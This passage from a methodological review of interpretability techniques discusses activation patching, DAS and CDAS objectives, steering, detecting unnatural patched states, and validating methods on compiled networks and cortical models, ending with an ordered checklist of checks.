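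Step 3 also applies to another of their templates, "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very". At "very" in layer 12, the DAS direction has an effect of 0.49 T, while the whole-state effect is close to zero (at most 0.042 T). Freezing attention removes only 12% of the learned effect, so a learned effect can be off-route even when it hardly depends on attention.

The comparison works best with a continuous measure such as log odds. In the six small models, DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 places, but its accuracy was significantly higher at only 8,800 of them. At 322 places, both methods got every test pair right, so accuracy couldn't have shown whether DAS had the larger effect.

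Controls with arbitrary labels or random weights help judge a method as a whole. *CausalGym* notes, for example, that DAS finds effects at every position even in a newly initialised model. Neither control measures how much of an effect the trained network produces at a particular place.

The three steps also have limits. The best context includes at most one other part of the sentence, and each patch replaces only the last token of a part. If information reaches the answer only through three parts together, the whole-state effect can be near zero, and step 3 would wrongly mark a real route as off-route. The steps also compare only the sizes of effects, so a ratio of 1 doesn't show that a direction carries the right variable. A ratio below 1 isn't evidence against a method, because the learned patch acts alone while the reference may include help from a second region. The check needs at most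 five patched runs per test pair, plus the runs that select the context, so it is practical for routine use. Tanyel and Ayvaz provide a software library, OwnEffect, that computes the quantities.

Activation steering requires a different comparison because it adds a vector instead of copying a state. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether steering recreates the state a model naturally uses for a task. If it does, copying the natural state at that layer should work, and so should a steering vector about as long as the natural change. Neither worked in the two settings they selected, one with a Qwen model and one with a Llama model. Copying the state at one layer produced less than 2% of the reference effect, which was measured by patching all the remaining layers, and steering at the natural scale had a similarly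 small effect. The vectors that did work were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change, and produced 54% and 82% of the reference effect, respectively. These results show that a steering vector can succeed without reproducing the natural state, though two settings can't show how common this is.

### Flagging unnatural states

The *reward-lens* library warns researchers when a patched state is unusual. The software records each component's states on ordinary inputs and calculates their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the numbers in a state vary together. For a patched state a, it then calculates the Mahalanobis distance,

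D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)).

Mahalanobis distance takes correlations into account. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The state (1.5, 1.5) is about 1.5 from the mean, while (1.5, −1.5) is about 6.7 from it. Each number in the second state is ordinary by itself, but the combination is rare. Patching one number at a time easily creates combinations like this.

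By default, the software flags a patch if D exceeds 2. That threshold makes sense for states with one or two dimensions, but not thousands. The average of D² over natural states equals the number of dimensions, which is 4,096 for the two reward models tested in the paper. A typical natural state would have a distance of about 64, so the formula as published would flag nearly all natural states along with the patched ones. It would be better to set the threshold using natural states not used to calculate μ and Σ, for example at the distance that 95% of them stay below.

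The software then labels each flagged patch harmless if it changes the reward by less than a tenth of the original difference between the two answers, and pernicious otherwise. It also reports a reliability score, which is 1 minus the share of components labeled pernicious, and warns the user if the score is below 0.7.

This rule relies on the effect the researcher is evaluating. In Grant and colleagues' four-input network, B1 + m and B2 + m are both unnatural states that change the answer, so the rule would treat them alike, even though only B1 + m depends on the dormant unit u₃. A patch with a small effect can also cause a dormant behavioural change, which would alter the answer in another context. The *reward-lens* paper itself calls the check "a partial mitigation, not a solution". Liu and Chen's experiments with planted pathways support that caution, because the distance measures they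 tested were often no better than guessing.

### Bringing states back to the natural range

Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched state to the nearest blend of natural states, although such a blend may not be natural itself. They also suggest projecting the state onto the main directions in which nearby natural states vary.

Suppose a model stores the days of the week as seven equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1. The straight line from Monday to Friday passes within 0.22 of the centre, where no natural state lies. Every point on that line is already a blend of Monday and Friday, so projecting it onto the set of blends of natural states would not move it.

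*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a way around this problem. The researchers fitted a curved surface to a model's states on questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and steered along that surface. This produced outputs closer to the model's natural ones than steering in a straight line did. They also started with a natural sequence of outputs and searched for states that would produce it. These states followed nearly the same path as the fitted surface, which is good evidence that the surface matches how the model's outputs vary on these tasks. The method depends on having a concept with a simple shape to fit, though, and natural-looking outputs don't establish that later layers reached them in the usual way.

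### Training towards natural states or outputs

Grant and colleagues' counterfactual latent loss discourages unnatural states while a method is still learning where to intervene. Let ĥ be the patched state, and let c be the average of natural states in which the hypothesised variables have the values that the patch should produce. The loss is

½|ĥ − c|² − ½ cos(ĥ, c),

so it falls as the patched state gets closer to c and points in a more similar direction. In a model with 7 billion parameters, they added this loss to the usual DAS objective. With a small weight on the new loss, the patched states diverged less from natural ones and interchange intervention accuracy didn't fall.

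On their artificial ten-class task, they applied the loss separately to each variable's subspace and removed the usual objective. The earth mover's distance between patched and natural states fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed about the same (0.997 before, 0.999 after). This training never used the network's answers, so it couldn't reward a direction for having a larger effect.

But the average state c can be a bad target. In the four-input network, the average of the two class-A states counts as class B, so training towards it would pull the patch towards the wrong class. The ten-class task avoided this problem because the states of each class formed a single cluster. Grant and colleagues used only simple artificial data to test the version without the usual objective.

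In 2026, Yuntai Bao and colleagues proposed CDAS, a method with a different objective that aims for natural outputs instead of natural states. As Tanyel and Ayvaz describe it, CDAS keeps the patching step of DAS but trains the patched run to match the source run's probabilities for every possible next token. It measures the mismatch by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the source run gives "terrible" a probability of 60%, cross-entropy would keep rewarding a patch for raising that probability towards 100%. The CDAS objective is instead lowest when the patched run gives 60% and also matches the probabilities of all the other tokens.

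Training with the CDAS objective largely removed the inflation at the readout. The median effect for each model was between 0.91 and 1.06 T, although individual cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 T. The objective helped much less inside the network. Tanyel and Ayvaz identified 4,630 places where whole-state patching had no clear positive effect. Directions trained with CDAS had off-route effects at 3,720 of them, compared with 4,300 for cross-entropy. The objective rewards reproducing the source run's full output even at a place that contributes nothing to it, so it still pushes training toward an unused route.

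### Why closeness isn't enough

A patch can activate a dormant pathway without moving the state far. Patching along one direction never moves the state further than the natural change between the two runs, so a limit on the size of the change would never rule out such a patch.

In the three-neuron network, the dormant neuron h₂ had to move by 2 to produce the full change in the output. If its weight were 200 instead of 2, a movement of 0.02 would have the same effect.

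Mahalanobis distance could detect a small change in the patched state if states normally vary little in that direction, because it scales each change by the normal variation. But this requires accurately estimating very small variations in a space with thousands of dimensions. It also can't identify a route that the patch activates later in the network, where the change may have a much larger effect.

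Researchers should also look at what happens after the patch, either by comparing which units are active, as Grant and colleagues do, or by holding later neurons within their usual ranges, as Liu and Chen do. Neither method is reliable when each value is within its usual range but the combination is unusual.

### Changing the procedure

If a result describes the system, it should hold when arbitrary choices in the procedure change. One test is to compare noising with denoising. A large difference between them means that a component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in GPT-2 small both ways and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order.

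| Task | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, with one word changed from singular to plural or back | 0.996 |
| IOI, with the names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | 0.513 |
| IOI, with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt | 0.509 |

In larger models, the correlation fell as low as 0.15 for IOI with unrelated names and 0.10 for greater-than. The two procedures agree best when the clean and corrupted prompts are very similar, so agreement on such prompts supports only a narrow claim. Also testing prompts that differ more would show whether the claim holds for larger changes.

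In a linear network, patching in either direction between two runs changes the output by the same amount, because the network has no interactions. Agreement between the two directions therefore can't rule out a dormant pathway. In the three-neuron network, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 between x = 1 and x = 5 changes the output by 4 whichever run supplies the value.

When researchers ablate part of a model, they can compare several replacement values. If performance drops much more with zero than with the best constant, that suggests the zero itself is causing damage. In brain experiments, they can vary how long they silence an area, or shine the same light on animals that lack the light-sensitive protein.

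Testing in new contexts can reveal dormant behavioural changes and directions that work only for particular training examples, but not a push that affects all inputs in the same way. Even on new prompts from the RAVEL benchmark, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that cross-entropy DAS exceeded the total effect in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could do so.

Testing components in groups can reveal contributions that separate tests miss. For two components, the additional effect is

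effect of patching both − effect of patching the first − effect of patching the second.

In the redundant network, either A or B is enough to switch Y on. Replacing one of them in the x = 1 run does not change Y, but replacing both lowers Y from 1 to 0, so the additional effect is 1. For the two early MLPs that Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated in GPT-2 small, the additional effect is 0.216 points.

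For larger groups, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects plus one such term for every subset of two or more components. A faithfulness test patches everything outside the proposed circuit at once, so its score includes these terms and can look good because harmful and helpful interactions cancel. In practice, researchers have to choose groups likely to matter, such as heads with similar functions or heads that send information to one another.

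### Systems with known answers

The most direct way to evaluate a method is to test it on a system whose mechanism is known. Jonas and Kording did this with a microprocessor, and Liu and Chen did it by planting pathways in language models. Researchers often use transformers compiled from programs with Tracr. The program specifies which components should matter, so researchers can count how many of them a method finds and how many others it wrongly includes.

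Compiled networks, however, keep their computations unusually separate. Tracr gives each program variable its own set of directions, orthogonal to all the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A patch to one component therefore affects only the operations that use its output. An interaction can arise only if one of those operations also uses another value that differs between the two inputs, as when it compares two counts.

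Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions in 129 Tracr programs. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output. A method could therefore score well on these programs even if it handled interactions badly. The programs also hide problems with overlapping concepts, because changing one variable in a compiled network doesn't change any other.

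*InterpBench* (2024) provides networks that have known circuits but whose weights are closer to those of ordinary networks. It contains 85 transformers trained to follow the circuits of Tracr programs, and one trained to follow a simplified version of the IOI circuit. The IOI network has six layers with four heads each, compared with twelve layers of twelve heads in GPT-2 small. The count of 99 covers only the compiled programs in the benchmark's collection, so interactions in the trained networks may be larger.

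The trained networks are trained to respond to patches as the intended circuit would. The correct answer is therefore known, but patching methods may also find these networks easier to analyse than networks trained only to perform a task. Success on them is good evidence that a method works on a clean circuit, but weaker evidence that it would work in a large language model.

### Predicting unseen perturbations of cortex

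Researchers can't compile a brain from a program, but they can build a model from recordings and test whether it predicts the results of interventions it wasn't fitted to. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026) first tried this on simulated circuits whose connections they knew.

Two reference circuits each had two areas, A and B, of 250 spiking neurons. B sent signals back to A only in the second circuit. The circuits were tuned so that corresponding neurons had almost identical average activity when nobody intervened. In both, a stimulus activated the two areas together on about half the trials, called hits, and activated neither on the rest. Recordings of overall activity therefore gave little indication of whether B influenced A.

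The researchers recorded 2,000 trials from each circuit, fitted two kinds of model to half of them and kept the other half for testing. One was a standard recurrent network with smoothly varying units and unrestricted connections. The other included several facts about cortex. Its neurons spiked, each neuron was either excitatory or inhibitory, inhibitory neurons connected only within their own area, and training favoured sparse connections between areas. They then simulated silencing or activating B without refitting the models.

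The table shows how much area A's activity differs between each model and its reference circuit, so lower numbers are better. The last four rows come from versions of the biological model with one feature removed.

| Model | Circuit 1, no light | Circuit 1, light | Circuit 2, no light | Circuit 2, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.16 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| Biological model | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
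| Neurons can both excite and inhibit | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 2.21 |
| Inhibition between areas allowed | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 1.19 |
| No preference for sparse connections | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| No spikes | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The standard network matched the unperturbed trials slightly better than the biological model did, but it was much worse at predicting the effects of light. Silencing B in the standard network turned every trial into a hit, whereas silencing B had no effect on the hit rate in the first reference circuit and lowered it by only 3 percentage points in the second. Averaged over silencing and activation in both circuits, the error in the predicted change was 48.5 percentage points for the standard network and 7 for the biological model.

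Sourmpis and colleagues found the same reversal in recordings from mice, where the standard network did better on ordinary trials and worse on perturbed ones. A good fit to unperturbed activity is therefore poor evidence that a model has the right connections. The simulated comparison somewhat favours the biological model, because the reference circuits were also made of spiking excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Some of the perturbed results are also uncertain, such as the standard network's score of 1.15, which has a 95% interval of ±1.07.

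Correctly predicting the effect of one perturbation doesn't validate every connection in a model. A model could predict what happens when light silences a whole area and still be wrong about individual neurons. The comparison also assumes the light silenced the same cells in the animal that the researchers silenced in the model. If the light spread into neighbouring tissue, an accurate model could fail the test, and an inaccurate one could pass because its errors happened to offset the effect of the spread.

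### An order for the checks

Researchers can run the checks in the following order and, after each one, state only the claim it supports. Failing a later check doesn't necessarily undermine an earlier claim. For instance, an effect that the whole state doesn't produce may still show what a component can do.

1. **Try the method on known systems.** Include one that contains the mechanism and one that doesn't, such as a network with random weights. If the method succeeds on both, researchers can claim that it detects this kind of mechanism in systems like those tested.
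2. **Intervene on new examples.** A consistent effect supports the claim that setting this part to these values can change the output.
3. **Measure the whole-state effect at the same place.** If it is clearly above zero, researchers can claim that the network carries some of the difference between the inputs through that place, and should use the whole-state effect as the estimate of how much. Neuroscientists have no equivalent step, because they can't copy an area's complete state from one trial to another.
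4. **Compare the patched state and later activity with natural examples.** If both stay within the range of natural examples that the researcher held out, the permitted claim is that the effect shows no detectable dependence on unnatural activity.
5. **Use both noising and denoising, with several replacement values.** If the results agree, researchers can claim that the effect doesn't depend strongly on which of the two inputs supplies the rest of the network, or on the choice of replacement.
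6. **Test the component together with likely backups and partners.** If the joint effects match the sum of the separate ones, researchers can treat the separate effects as additive within the groups they tested.
7. **Repeat steps 2 to 6 on different kinds of input.** Each claim then extends to the kinds of input on which its check succeeded.
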